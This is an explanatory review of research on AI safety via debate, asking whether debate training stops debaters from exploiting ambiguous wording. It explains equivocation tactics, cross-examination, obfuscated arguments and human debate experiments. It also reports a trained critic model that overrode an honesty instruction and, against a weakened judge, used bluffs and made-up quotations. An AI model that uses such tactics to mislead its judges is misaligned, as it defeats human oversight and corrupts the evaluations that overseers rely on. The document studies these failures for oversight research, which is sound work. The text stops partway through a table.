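# Does debate training reduce the exploitation of ambiguity? The evidence from experiments with human and language-model debaters

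## What debate training is and what would count as evidence

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two AI debaters argue before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model. The judge picks a winner, and training rewards that debater. Proponents hope this favours honest answers, because each debater gains by pointing out the other's mistakes. Ambiguous language is a known weakness of the method, because a debater with a wrong answer can use a word in one sense at one step of an argument and in another sense at the next, so that each step looks sound. The question is whether debate training makes this trick fail more often or leads debaters to use it less.

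Nobody has shown whether debate training reduces the exploitation of ambiguity. No experiment published up to late 2026 appears to have counted how often debaters exploit ambiguity before and after training. The nearest evidence is indirect and mixed. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve mathematics problems while a copy of it attacked the solutions. The solver learned to exploit the judge's errors much less than a solver trained without an opponent, but the attacking copy learned to quibble about ambiguous wording in the problems. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), in its review of earlier work, describes debate as a promising training method and the exploitation of judges as an unsolved problem.

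### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a game between two agents. Both see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge reads the exchange and decides who won. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one agent gains, the other loses. Both debaters can be copies of a single model, which improves by playing against itself. This technique, called self-play, was also used to train the strongest Go programs.

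*AI Safety via Debate* gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate stays short because it follows one line of objection and reply until it reaches something the judge can assess, rather than listing everything relevant to the choice. This also means the judge looks closely at only one part of an argument at a time, which helps a debater who uses the same word in different senses in different parts.

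Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, told the interviewer Daniel Filan that a single debate gives no particular reason to trust the answer, since the losing side may have missed the best criticism. The idea is that a model trained for a long time to win debates ends up giving correct answers, so users can take its opening answer and skip the debate.

Debate training relies on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and not in others. If it does hold, they hope that both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing strategy.

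They support the hope with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. In the analogy, a fast algorithm H replaces the human judge and accepts or rejects a statement. If one agent offers evidence x for an answer to question q, the judge can settle questions of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) accepts". If an opponent then replies with y, the judge can settle questions of the form "there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts". Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". With a number of turns that grows polynomially with the size of the question, optimal play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The result assumes optimal play and a judge that applies a fixed test, and neither assumption holds for a debate in ordinary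 English judged by a tired human.

The one experiment in the 2018 paper used no language, but it shows how much a dishonest debater can gain by not being tied to one claim. Two players saw a handwritten digit, and the judge, an image classifier, saw only the six pixels they chose to reveal. One player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels, and 88.9% of the time with debate if the dishonest player had to name a false digit at the start and stick to it. When that player could leave the claim open and win on any wrong verdict, accuracy fell to 74.4%. With four pixels the drop was steeper, from 85.2% to 59.7%. The players chose their pixels by search, without any training, so the experiment did not test debate training.

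### Equivocation and its relatives

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Fallacies* defines equivocation as an argument that exploits a term or phrase whose meaning changes between one occurrence and the next. In the stock example, death is the end of life and the end of life is happiness, so to die is to be happy. Both premises are acceptable only if "end" means stopping in the first and purpose in the second.

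In *Writeup*, a report on OpenAI's 2019 experiments with human debaters, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe how a dishonest debater can exploit ambiguity even when an opponent challenges the argument. The debater asserts X, asserts that X implies Y, and concludes Y. X has a weak reading, which is true but does not imply Y, and a strong reading, which implies Y but is false. The debater defends the weak reading if the opponent attacks X, and switches to the strong one if the opponent attacks the step from X to Y. Their proposed remedy is cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent that has not seen the later debate.

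They compare the trick to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, which is close but not identical. Nicholas Shackel, the philosopher who coined the term, named it after a kind of medieval castle in which a safe but unpleasant stone tower on a mound (the motte) stands beside pleasant land that is hard to defend (the bailey). People advance an attractive claim that is hard to defend, then retreat to a safer one under attack. Writing on the blog of the Oxford Uehiro Centre, Shackel insists that this is not strictly equivocation, because it usually involves two different claims rather than one sentence with two meanings. It becomes equivocation when a single ambiguous statement covers both claims. Shackel's example is "morality is socially constructed", which sounds like radical relativism until the speaker explains that "morality" meant only people's beliefs about right and wrong.

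Counting cases of equivocation requires separating them from cases where a debater drops a bold claim for a modest one. A careful judge can see that kind of retreat in the text, whereas equivocation leaves the words the same. Debaters can also gain from unclear language without using a double meaning, such as by dodging a question or complaining about how it was phrased. The critic in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues did the latter, for instance by asking whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. This is ambiguity exploitation in a broad sense but not equivocation, and a study that lumped the two together could report a change in one as a change in the other.

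### What "honest" can mean

"Honest debate training" can refer to quite different training setups. The 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues rewards debaters only for winning, so any honesty would arise because it helps them win. They stress that neither debater is forced to lie, since each picks its own answer and both may defend the same one.

An experimenter can also tell a debater to be honest. Kenton and colleagues tried this with an "Honest Broker" prompt, which told the critic to confirm correct solutions and attack only flaws that mattered. But the critic's reward rose whenever the judge rejected the solution, and in this experiment the reward overrode the instruction. By late in training, the critic rarely conceded anything and behaved just like a critic told from the start to argue against the solution.

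In many other experiments, the "honest" debater is the one assigned to defend the answer the researchers know is right. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) used this setup in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, with questions about short stories. One copy of a model defended the correct answer and another copy defended the most tempting wrong one. Training rewarded both copies for persuading the judge, so the same model practised defending truths and falsehoods. Judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge picks the right answer, rose by four percentage points, but this does not show whether the model became any less willing to mislead.

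Assigning sides is still useful. Irving and colleagues argue that if a player assigned to honesty beats every liar, then honesty is the best strategy, and an agent trained to play optimally would adopt it. But real training reaches only approximately optimal play, and they concede that their hope for honesty under those conditions is "far from a solid argument".

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

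Much of the evidence for debate supports the claim that debate helps a judge, which can be true even if training has not changed anyone's behaviour. The usual comparison is with consultancy, in which the judge hears a single adviser who may be defending a wrong answer. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced that baseline and, without training a model, found that human judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people and 74% after consultancies. With AI models the benefit is less consistent. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found significant gains over consultancy in three of five pairings of debater and judge, on code and logic tasks. Debate helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims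 instead of just summarising them.

A second claim is that training makes the honest side better at exposing equivocation, and a third is that training makes equivocation rarer. The second can be true without the third. Debaters have no reason to try a trick that opponents always catch, but if both debaters are copies of one improving model, practice may improve their equivocation as fast as their ability to expose it. Exposures would then rise while equivocation became more common.

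Equivocation could also become rarer without debaters becoming more honest. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by cutting back its reasoning, the critic came to rely on bluffs and made-up quotations. A debater that wins more often by fabricating than by equivocating will equivocate less, but that isn't progress. A drop in equivocation also might not last. Irving and colleagues worry about a cycle in which both agents learn to be honest and then forget how to expose lies because there are none to expose, after which one of them goes back to lying and wins for a while. Measuring equivocation only during the honest phase would make the training look more successful than it was.

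### Counting equivocations

A simple scheme keeps these claims apart. Let e be the share of debates that contain an equivocation. Let x be the share of those equivocations that the opponent exposes, and a the share of exposures that the judge accepts. Suppose that there is at most one equivocation per debate, and that it succeeds unless the opponent exposes it and the judge accepts the exposure. The judge then defuses a fraction xa of all equivocations, and the share of debates in which one succeeds is

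e(1 − xa).

The claim about exposure is that training raises x. The claim about rarity is that training lowers e. Here is an invented case, per thousand debates, in which e rises from 0.4 to 0.6, x rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and a stays at 0.7:

| Invented numbers | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Debates with an equivocation | 400 | 600 |
| Equivocations the opponent exposes | 200 | 480 |
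| Exposures the judge accepts | 140 | 336 |
| Equivocations that succeed | 260 | 264 |

The honest side has become far better at exposing ambiguity, but the outcome is slightly worse (0.264 against 0.26), so someone who measured only exposure would mistakenly report a success.

The judge also sets a limit that debating skill cannot remove. If *a* is 0.7, 30% of equivocations still succeed even when a perfect opponent exposes every one. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, point out that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one. In their experiment, 369 people each judged a debate about a detective story, and rhetorical manipulation, including jargon, padding and fallacies, moved verdicts towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points. This gives reason to doubt that *a* is close to 1, but it does not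 measure *a*, because equivocation was not among the seven fallacies they used, and they left the other side's speeches unchanged when they inserted the manipulation, so no opponent answered it.

The formula overstates the damage when a judge notices a double meaning without help, as some will. It also leaves out false alarms, where a debater accuses an honest opponent of shifting meanings and the judge believes the accusation. A critic that wins by quibbling might produce many false alarms, so a serious study would need to count them too.

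Such a study would have people mark equivocations in transcripts from the same model before and after training, without knowing which transcripts were which. Because self-play changes both debaters at once, the trained model should also debate its untrained self. Matching an untrained equivocator with a trained opponent shows what has happened to x, and the reverse match shows whether the trained model still equivocates against an easy target. Kenton and colleagues already match models from different stages of training, but they do it to compare how often each side wins.

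Most experiments instead report judge accuracy, which doesn't determine any of the three quantities. Even in the most favourable case, where every successful equivocation causes a wrong verdict and nothing else does, an accuracy of 80% gives only one equation for three unknowns, e(1 − xa) = 0.2. That equation holds if a fifth of debates contain an equivocation and opponents expose none of them, but also if half of debates contain one, opponents expose three quarters of those, and judges accept 80% of the exposures.

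Judges in real debates also go wrong for many reasons other than ambiguity. Michael and colleagues attributed 46% of the errors in their human debates to the honest debater missing an important argument or piece of evidence. Better use of evidence would therefore raise accuracy even if debaters exploited ambiguity as much as before. A debater can also equivocate in support of a correct answer. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, whatever the reasoning, so a correct answer that rested on a double meaning would count as a success.

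## Why cross-examination should defeat equivocation in theory

Cross-examination is meant to stop a debater from waiting to see which step of its argument the opponent attacks before deciding what it meant. The opponent questions a copy of the debater from earlier in the debate, which has no information about which reading will turn out to be convenient. If the rule works, it raises x, the share of equivocations that opponents expose. The reasoning is simple when a claim has two readings, but needs much stronger assumptions when a concept is too large to define within the debate.

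### Two readings, two steps

The table shows the two-step argument Barnes and colleagues use to describe the problem, where X1 is the weak reading of X and X2 is the strong one.

| Reading of X | Step 1: X is true | Step 2: X implies Y |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | holds | fails |
| X2 | fails | holds |

The argument is unsound on either reading, because each reading makes at least one step fail. But every step holds on at least one reading, so when the honest debater attacks a single step, the dishonest debater can always choose a reading that makes it true. The honest debater therefore has to get the judge to apply the same reading to every step.

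The honest debater can ask which reading the opponent meant before choosing a step to attack. If the opponent answers X1, the honest debater attacks step 2, and if the opponent answers X2, step 1. The honest debater could also attack first and then explain that the reading that makes this step hold makes the other fail. That is harder for the judge, who then has to keep both steps in mind, which debate is meant to avoid.

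The judge cannot rule against everyone who speaks ambiguously, because honest debaters are ambiguous too when they have as little space as OpenAI's experiments allowed, which was 250 characters for a claim and everything supporting it.

Asking for clarification stops working when the full answer is longer than the judge can read. Suppose the meaning of X depends on 30 independent yes-or-no details and the transcript has room to settle only 10. That leaves 2^20 possible readings, about a million, and the dishonest debater needs only one that is true and another that implies Y. Barnes and colleagues expect this to happen often, because debate breaks a large question into small pieces, and each piece loses much of the context that fixed its meaning.

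### "Between 5 and 10"

They illustrate the remedy with a debate about counting primes. There are eight primes up to 20 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19), but the dishonest debater claims nine.

The honest debater objects that there are eight. The dishonest debater defends nine by claiming that there are five primes up to 10 and four above 10. The four is correct, so the honest debater disputes the five, and the next round is about whether there are five primes up to 10 or four.

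The dishonest debater now splits the range again, at 5. It claims two primes "between 5 and 10", which leaves three up to 5. The count of three is correct (2, 3 and 5). The count of two is correct if "between" includes 5, because 5 and 7 are both prime, but then 5 is counted twice and there are only four different primes in total. If "between" excludes 5, no prime is counted twice, but the upper half contains only one prime, 7.

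This example follows the X1/X2 pattern. The ambiguous claim X is "there are two primes between 5 and 10", which is true if the range includes 5 but supports the total only if the range excludes 5.

Before choosing what to attack, the honest debater asks a copy of its opponent to define "between 5 and 10" using inequality signs. The copy answers that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. The honest debater therefore contests the claim that there are two primes and quotes the definition. The judge only has to check the numbers from 6 to 10 to see that 7 is the only prime. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have accepted that claim and attacked the addition instead.

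An ordinary request for clarification might have worked just as well here, since one short answer removes the ambiguity. The copy matters more when the dishonest debater can delay answering until it knows what its opponent will attack.

### Questioning a saved copy

Under the rules that Barnes and colleagues had reached by the end of 2019, a debate consists of short rounds. Each debater supports its position with two to four claims, objects to the other's claims, and then concedes or contests each objection against its own. The next round takes up one contested objection, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. Instead of making an argument, a debater may cross-examine:

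1. The debater picks something its opponent wrote earlier and asks about it in at most 200 characters.
2. The system restores a copy of the opponent as it was just after writing that text. The copy knows nothing of what came later and cannot communicate with other copies.
3. The copy answers in at most 200 characters.
4. The debater may ask several times, perhaps ten, and show the judge whichever answer it prefers.

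The judge does not read questions that nobody quotes. A question may suggest to the copy that a particular phrase is under suspicion, but it does not reveal which step the questioner will attack.

If the dishonest debater's copies answer consistently, they commit it to one row of the table, and the honest debater attacks the step that fails on that row. If the copies answer inconsistently, or the live debater later contradicts them, the honest debater can show the judge the conflicting answers.

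Asking ten copies of the debater the same question makes inconsistency hard to hide. If each copy chooses between two readings with equal probability, the chance that all ten agree is 1 in 512. If each copy is more likely than not to choose a particular reading, the chance that none of the ten chooses it is below 1 in 1,000.

A third option for a copy asked whether some claim C is true is to evade, perhaps by replying that the question is badly framed. Barnes and colleagues answer that a debater who will not commit to C cannot use C in its argument, because the opponent can quote the refusal. They call their general case for cross-examination "hand-wavy" and accept that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might defeat it.

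The freedom to choose which answer to show also helps a dishonest questioner. If each copy of an honest debater has a 5% chance of answering carelessly, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of ten copies will, and a dishonest opponent can quote that answer. A reader who commented on the writeup by Barnes and colleagues had a similar worry that, under a variant of the rule, a debater could ask something so obscure that two honest respondents would disagree. Cross-examination could therefore raise false alarms about honest debaters as well as expose dishonest ones. Training might reduce these false alarms by making honest answers more consistent, or it might teach debaters to look for slips.

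### The claimed rise from PSPACE to NEXP

The argument for cross-examination when one question is not enough comes from complexity theory. In it, a Turing machine (an idealised computer that changes only a small part of its memory at each step) runs for 2^n steps, and the dishonest debater lies about its final state.

If a machine's state is short enough to write down, ordinary debate can settle a dispute about the result of a long computation. The dishonest debater has to say what state the machine was in halfway through. Because the final state they claim is wrong, at least one half of the run must contain an error, so the honest debater picks that half and asks for its midpoint. Each round halves the disputed stretch, so 30 rounds reduce a run of about a billion steps to a single step, which the judge can check.

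Suppose instead that a state is longer than the whole transcript. The debaters can then only describe states, and many exact states fit any description. At first the honest debater can still cope, because the start and the claimed end are known exactly. Barnes and colleagues reason that one midpoint follows from the start and another leads to the claimed end, and that the honest debater can ask about a bit on which the two differ. (There is a single midpoint leading to the end only if the computation can also run backwards.) Two moves later, the start, middle and end of the disputed stretch are all vague. A huge number of readings of the middle may fit each half without any reading fitting both. This is equivocation again, with too many readings for any feasible number of questions to resolve.

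Cross-examination counters equivocation by saving a copy of the dishonest debater at the start of the debate. An opponent could ask that copy for any bit of any state in the computation. Suppose that for each bit the copy is more likely to give one answer than the other. The likelier answers then form a complete record of the computation, even though nobody has written it down. Because the record leads to a false result, it must contain an incorrect step. The honest debater can predict the answers, so it finds that step and steers the debate to it.

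Only a few bits matter in that step, so the judge can read them. If the dishonest debater states them as recorded, the judge sees an illegal step. If it changes one, the honest debater asks the saved copy for that bit and shows the judge the contradiction.

This idea underlies the claimed rise from PSPACE to NEXP. Ordinary debate cannot go beyond PSPACE, which limits memory but not time, because a computer could work out who should win by trying every possible line of play, using only about as much memory as one transcript takes up. NEXP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time. Such a proof may be exponentially long, too long for a judge to read. With cross-examination, the saved copy's possible answers serve as that proof, and the judge inspects only the few places that the debaters dispute. NEXP contains PSPACE, and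 researchers generally think it is larger. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* accordingly lists debate with cross-examination separately from plain debate.

### What the argument takes for granted

The NEXP result requires debaters with unlimited computing power, because the honest debater has to find one bad step in an exponentially long record, which no real system could do by searching. In the primes debate, the honest debater only had to understand two meanings of "between". A limit on computing power therefore undermines the claim about NEXP but not the simple dilemma, and much everyday equivocation may be closer to the primes case.

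The saved copies must also have no information about later events and must not coordinate. This is easier to arrange with software than with people, since a developer can store a model's state and restore it later.

Each debater must be able to predict the other's answers. Barnes and colleagues reason that the debaters are copies of each other, so each knows whatever the other knows. But copies don't necessarily know the same things, since one may spend its effort building an argument while the other looks for holes in it. In a small case, the honest debater can ask instead of predicting. In the Turing-machine case, it cannot ask about every bit, so it has to know the answers before choosing where to steer.

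The judge has to recognise a contradiction. This is easy when the answers are bits, but in English two answers can differ in wording without conflicting, or look alike while differing on the point that matters. Cross-examination shows the judge the evidence of equivocation, but a, the share of exposures the judge accepts, still depends on the judge.

The rules also require the judge to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest. The judge can then accept whatever both debaters agree on, and look for evidence of a lie instead of weighing two cases against each other. The assumption may be false, but Barnes and colleagues argue that this does not harm optimal play, because honesty is optimal if it beats every dishonest strategy, regardless of how the judge treats a debate between two liars.

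Even if honest play would win, a model might not learn it in training. Early on, both debaters may be somewhat dishonest, and a judge who reliably prefers only complete honesty may not consistently reward a debater for being a little less misleading.

### Does the game have an equilibrium?

Barnes and colleagues also suspect that the game with cross-examination has no equilibrium, meaning that one side could always do better by changing strategy. A dishonest debater benefits from giving answers consistent with those of its saved copies, but also from being unpredictable to its opponent, which is another copy of the same model.

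They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies of one another. Teammates lose unless they make the same move, and they cannot coordinate in secret. If a team settles on rock, its opponents can foresee that and play paper. If teammates each choose at random to avoid this, they match only a third of the time. A finite two-player game always has an equilibrium if each side can randomise freely over its moves, but to randomise as a team, these teammates would need to toss a coin that only they can see.

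This matters because the hope is that debate training will make debaters honest at equilibrium. Without an equilibrium, training has nothing to converge to, and Barnes and colleagues expect that it might behave strangely or unstably. An honest debater doesn't need to be unpredictable, so the instability might fade once both sides are honest. But the argument doesn't show that training would make both sides honest.

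### Flaws that nobody can find

Cross-examination stops a debater from shifting their argument, but this helps only if the honest debater can then find the flaw. In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano described arguments in which neither debater can find the flaw, which they called obfuscated arguments. They presented cross-examination as the solution to ambiguity, but listed obfuscated arguments as a separate, open problem.

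Their simplest example is whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes, has any prime factors. The honest debater can show that it is composite by running a primality test and proving that the test is reliable. In a slightly more careful version of the original argument, the dishonest debater picks a dividing point and claims that no prime factor lies below it and that none lies between it and the square root of the number. Together these claims would imply that the number is prime, since every composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root.

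The honest debater knows that exactly one of the claims is false but cannot tell which. If it could always tell, it could halve the range each round and factor the number in about a thousand rounds. Meanwhile, the dishonest debater can say that the honest proof must also contain an error, without being able to say where. Barnes and Christiano do not think this case would defeat debate, because the honest debater might persuade the judge that checking a primality proof is much easier than finding a factor. But they found similar arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and those were harder to tell apart from honest arguments.

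Their recipe in formal logic shows that a debater can defend a false statement without using ambiguity. To defend a false statement F, the debater picks an unrelated statement A that has an even chance of being true, and makes two claims, "A" and "A implies F". The second claim is false if A is true, and the first is false if A is false. The debater then picks another even-chance statement, B, and supports "A" with two further claims, "B implies A" and "if B implies A, then A". The debater supports "A implies F" in the same way with a third statement, C. Exactly one of these four new claims is false, and each is equally likely to be false. After ten rounds of splitting claims this way, there are 1,024 claims, and exactly one is false.

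Every symbol in this argument keeps the same meaning throughout, so a saved copy of the debater would define A, B and C exactly as the live debater does. Cross-examination would therefore reveal no inconsistency.

| | Equivocation | Obfuscated argument |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the trouble | A claim changes meaning between steps | Neither debater can locate the false step |
| With every meaning fixed | The honest debater can attack the step that fails | The false step is still hidden |
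| Effect of cross-examination | Exposes the shift or prevents it | None, if the answers are consistent |

Obfuscated arguments also undercut the complexity results. Barnes and Christiano point out that both the PSPACE and the NEXP results assume debaters with unlimited computation. They argue that if debaters can do only a polynomial amount of computation, a judge can trust only conclusions in MA, the class of problems in which a "yes" has a short proof that a fast checker, which may use random numbers, can verify. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) repeats the NEXP result for unlimited debaters and adds that it remains unclear whether debate will work with limited ones.

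Training debaters not to use ambiguity may also encourage obfuscation. Barnes and Christiano remark that the benefit of obfuscation is less obvious in free-form debates, because a dishonest debater already has other tactics, including ambiguity. If cross-examination made ambiguity ineffective, obfuscation would become more attractive, and equivocation would fall without the debaters becoming more honest.

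### Later protocols

Two later protocols deal with obfuscation. One, from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), changes the critic's task. A prover, Alice, breaks her claim into subclaims. An estimator, Bob, gives the probability that each subclaim is true, and does not have to find the false one. Alice then picks a probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim, and at the end human judgement replaces Bob's estimates. Alice earns reward when she correctly predicts the direction of Bob's errors.

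Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, and she earns little because Bob's estimate for it is off by only 0.1. If she obfuscates again in the next round, his error shrinks to about 0.01. Alice loses if she cannot point to a mistake in Bob's estimates, unlike under the older rules, where Bob had to point to the flaw or lose.

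The drawback is that some honest arguments fail too. Alice can count on winning only with stable arguments, in which small doubts about the subclaims cause only small doubts about the conclusion. Formally, if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, critics would have to overturn a quarter of those favourable studies to reverse the majority, which gives ρ = 4. A long proof in which every line must be right is far less stable. Three of the paper's authors later found an error in the main theorem and repaired it by changing the definition of stability.

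Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) obtained stronger guarantees for the same class of problems in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. In their protocol, Alice says which of her subclaims are true. Bob can win at once by showing that her conclusion depends too delicately on them. Otherwise he picks one subclaim at random, favouring those that matter more, and the debate continues on that one until a person judges the last. Whenever Alice's answer is wrong, the subclaim Bob picks has at least a 1 in ρ chance of leading to another wrong answer. With ρ = 4 and three levels, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching her, and repeating the debate raises the odds. If each claim had 99 subclaims, checking every one at the last level would mean judging about 970,000.

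Honesty is a dominant strategy in this game, meaning it is the best policy whatever the opponent does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy may depend on Alice's. Li and colleagues expect dominant strategies to make training more stable, which would be an advantage over cross-examination if that game really has no equilibrium. They also proved that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it can access human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers.

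Neither protocol has a step for settling what a claim means. Both papers discuss "fuzzy" human judgement, but they address the risk that people misjudge individual pieces of evidence, not the risk that a word changes its meaning. In the mathematics, every subclaim has one correct answer, so a phrase cannot be true on one reading and false on another.

The X1/X2 argument shows what goes wrong without that assumption. Suppose Alice supports Y with two subclaims, "X" and "X implies Y", and the rules allow arguments that need both to be true. Bob picks one at random. If he picks "X", Alice defends it as X1, and if he picks "X implies Y", she defends it by reading X as X2. A judge who sees only the chosen subclaim finds it true either way, so Alice never loses, although Y is false. The proof by Li and colleagues relies on a wrong conclusion having at least one wrong subclaim beneath it, which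 does not hold when X changes meaning between subclaims. They also require that people can easily verify how the subclaims combine, so a careful judge might notice the double meaning at that stage, but the debate was meant to help the judge notice it.

Prover-estimator debate has something close to a saved copy. In the last round, Alice answers a fresh query for the relevant pieces of her underlying proof without seeing the rest of the debate, so she cannot tailor her answer to it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply this only to the lowest level of the argument, so a word could still change its meaning in the higher-level claims.

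The same gap affects a newer measure of the judge's work in a debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the fewest bits of a debate that a judge must inspect to decide it correctly. In a debate written in English, the judge may also have to read a lot of text to learn what those bits mean, and a dishonest debater can exploit any ambiguity in that text. A protocol for ordinary language would therefore still need cross-examination, or some other way of fixing meanings, before the guarantees against obfuscation could apply.

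## The human debates that found the problem

The first evidence that equivocation can win debates came from human debaters. In 2019 and 2020, a team at OpenAI had people argue about physics puzzles before judges who knew little physics, and changed the rules whenever dishonest debaters found a way to win. The team trained no models. Its reports explain how equivocation works and why cross-examination should stop it, but not how often cross-examination did.

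### Why people stood in for models

A few months before the project began, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) explained why researchers should run debate experiments with people. Language models could not yet debate in ordinary language, but researchers could already study whether human judges can tell honest arguments from dishonest ones. Two people could play the debaters until models were good enough.

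The paper describes some informal debates held earlier at OpenAI. In one, two experts argued about whether two classes of computational problem are probably equal. The layperson misunderstood the question and believed the liar, and the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. In a second debate, on a different topic, judges could interrupt with questions, and all of them identified the honest debater. One debate of each kind is too few to tell whether the interruptions explain the different outcomes.

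*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* also warns that people may be bad at lying because they lack practice or dislike it. A trained model might not have this problem, so experiments in which honest debaters beat unskilled human liars could make debate look safer than it is.

### The design

Barnes and colleagues compare their problem to paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson, which would reward lazy and incorrect answers. They wanted rules under which a layperson's verdict would reward correct ones.

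Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful understanding but little mathematics. In one, a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts, and the reader has to work out whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same. In each debate, one debater defended the correct answer honestly, and the other defended a clearly worse answer by any means the rules allowed. The goal was for judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, taking at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide.

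The researchers looked for questions that attentive judges often got wrong but debaters could reliably get right, and that no single argument would settle. They had trouble with a question about slinkies because videos showed what a slinky does, but nobody on the team could find a convincing explanation of why it does that.

The researchers had first planned a more conventional experiment. Debaters would alternate statements of up to 350 characters, and many workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, would judge the transcripts. They would then compare the workers' accuracy with two baselines, which were the workers' accuracy before reading anything and after reading a single explanation of either the right or the wrong answer. The second baseline is close to what later researchers called consultancy.

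They dropped this plan partly because they worried that workers would rush. They also wanted honesty to have a large, obvious advantage, and checking for that was quicker than comparing averages. From then on they mostly used debaters and judges from inside the project. This helped them find flaws quickly but left them without a baseline for measuring how much each new rule helped.

### From evasion to equivocation

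The early debates had almost no structure, and dishonest debaters exploited this by evading questions. In one debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice's density varied from place to place. The dishonest debater avoided answering by asking what "the density varying" meant, and changed the subject with a new question. Judges struggled to keep track of which objections a debater had answered.

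Dishonest debaters also gained an advantage by speaking first and breaking down the problem in a misleading way. Each claim they then made could be true, and the honest debater ended up criticizing details instead of presenting a better analysis.

The researchers tried more capable judges who could question the debaters, but the debates still did not work reliably, even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. This suggested that the rules were at fault as well as the judges.

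The researchers therefore introduced the structure of claims, objections and narrower rounds described in the previous section. Both debaters moved at the same time, so neither could set the terms of the debate by going first. To make the test harder, the researchers let the dishonest debater choose which contested objection the next round would address.

The new structure made it harder for debaters to avoid a question, but it exposed the problem of ambiguity. A debater who had to defend one specific claim could still choose what the claim meant.

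Barnes told Filan (2021) that she first thought of making debaters write down in advance every claim they might need. This was impractical, because a debate can branch in too many directions and an opponent can look for a question the list doesn't cover. Christiano mentioned the difficulty to Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory. Voss suggested putting the question to a version of the debater that lacked the knowledge gained later in the debate, and this idea became cross-examination.

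### The iceberg

The team's main example of equivocation comes from a debate about an iceberg floating in a tub of water with a large air bubble inside the ice. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over.

"The iceberg" can mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air inside it. To see why this matters, suppose an iceberg has 100 litres of ice weighing 92 kilograms and a 30-litre air bubble below the waterline. A floating object displaces its own weight of water, and a litre of water weighs a kilogram, so the ice and air together displace 92 litres, ignoring the air's weight. When the air escapes, water fills the hole and the ice sinks until it displaces 92 litres by itself.

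| Volume below the waterline | Before the air escapes | After the air escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Ice | 62 litres | 92 litres |
| Air | 30 litres | 0 litres |
| Total | 92 litres | 92 litres |

The iceberg does sink lower, and the volume of ice under water rises by 30 litres. But this ice only takes up room that the air took up before, so the water level doesn't change and nothing spills.

If the honest debater disputes that the displacement increases, the dishonest debater can say that "the iceberg" means only the ice (X1 in the previous section), whose submerged volume has risen from 62 to 92 litres. If the honest debater disputes that the water spills over, the dishonest debater can say that "the iceberg" includes the air (X2), because an increase in the total displacement would raise the water.

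Barnes and colleagues found several more ambiguities in the phrase "the displacement due to the iceberg". It could refer to the volume of ice under water, at first 62 litres in the invented case, or to the volume of water that the weight of the ice pushes aside, 92 litres. "Weight" could mean mass times gravity or the slightly smaller downward force left after subtracting the buoyancy of the surrounding air. The phrase could also include displaced air. Any of these choices could decide whether a statement about displacement was correct, and a debater could exploit the ambiguity without having planned it.

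The honest debater could try to explain the switch to the judge by saying that the opponent had earlier relied on the total displacement increasing but was now defending only an increase for the ice. The researchers report that this did not seem to work reliably. Their suggested explanation takes up about 220 of the 250 characters a debater had for objections in a round. The judge also has to compare two stages of the argument to follow it, although under the rules judges were supposed to concentrate on the last one.

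Under cross-examination, the honest debater would ask a copy of the opponent whether "the iceberg's displacement" meant the volume of ice and air below the waterline or only the volume of ice. The next move would depend on the copies' most common answer:

| Answer | What the honest debater attacks | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Only the ice | The step from greater displacement to a spill | More ice under water does not mean a greater total |
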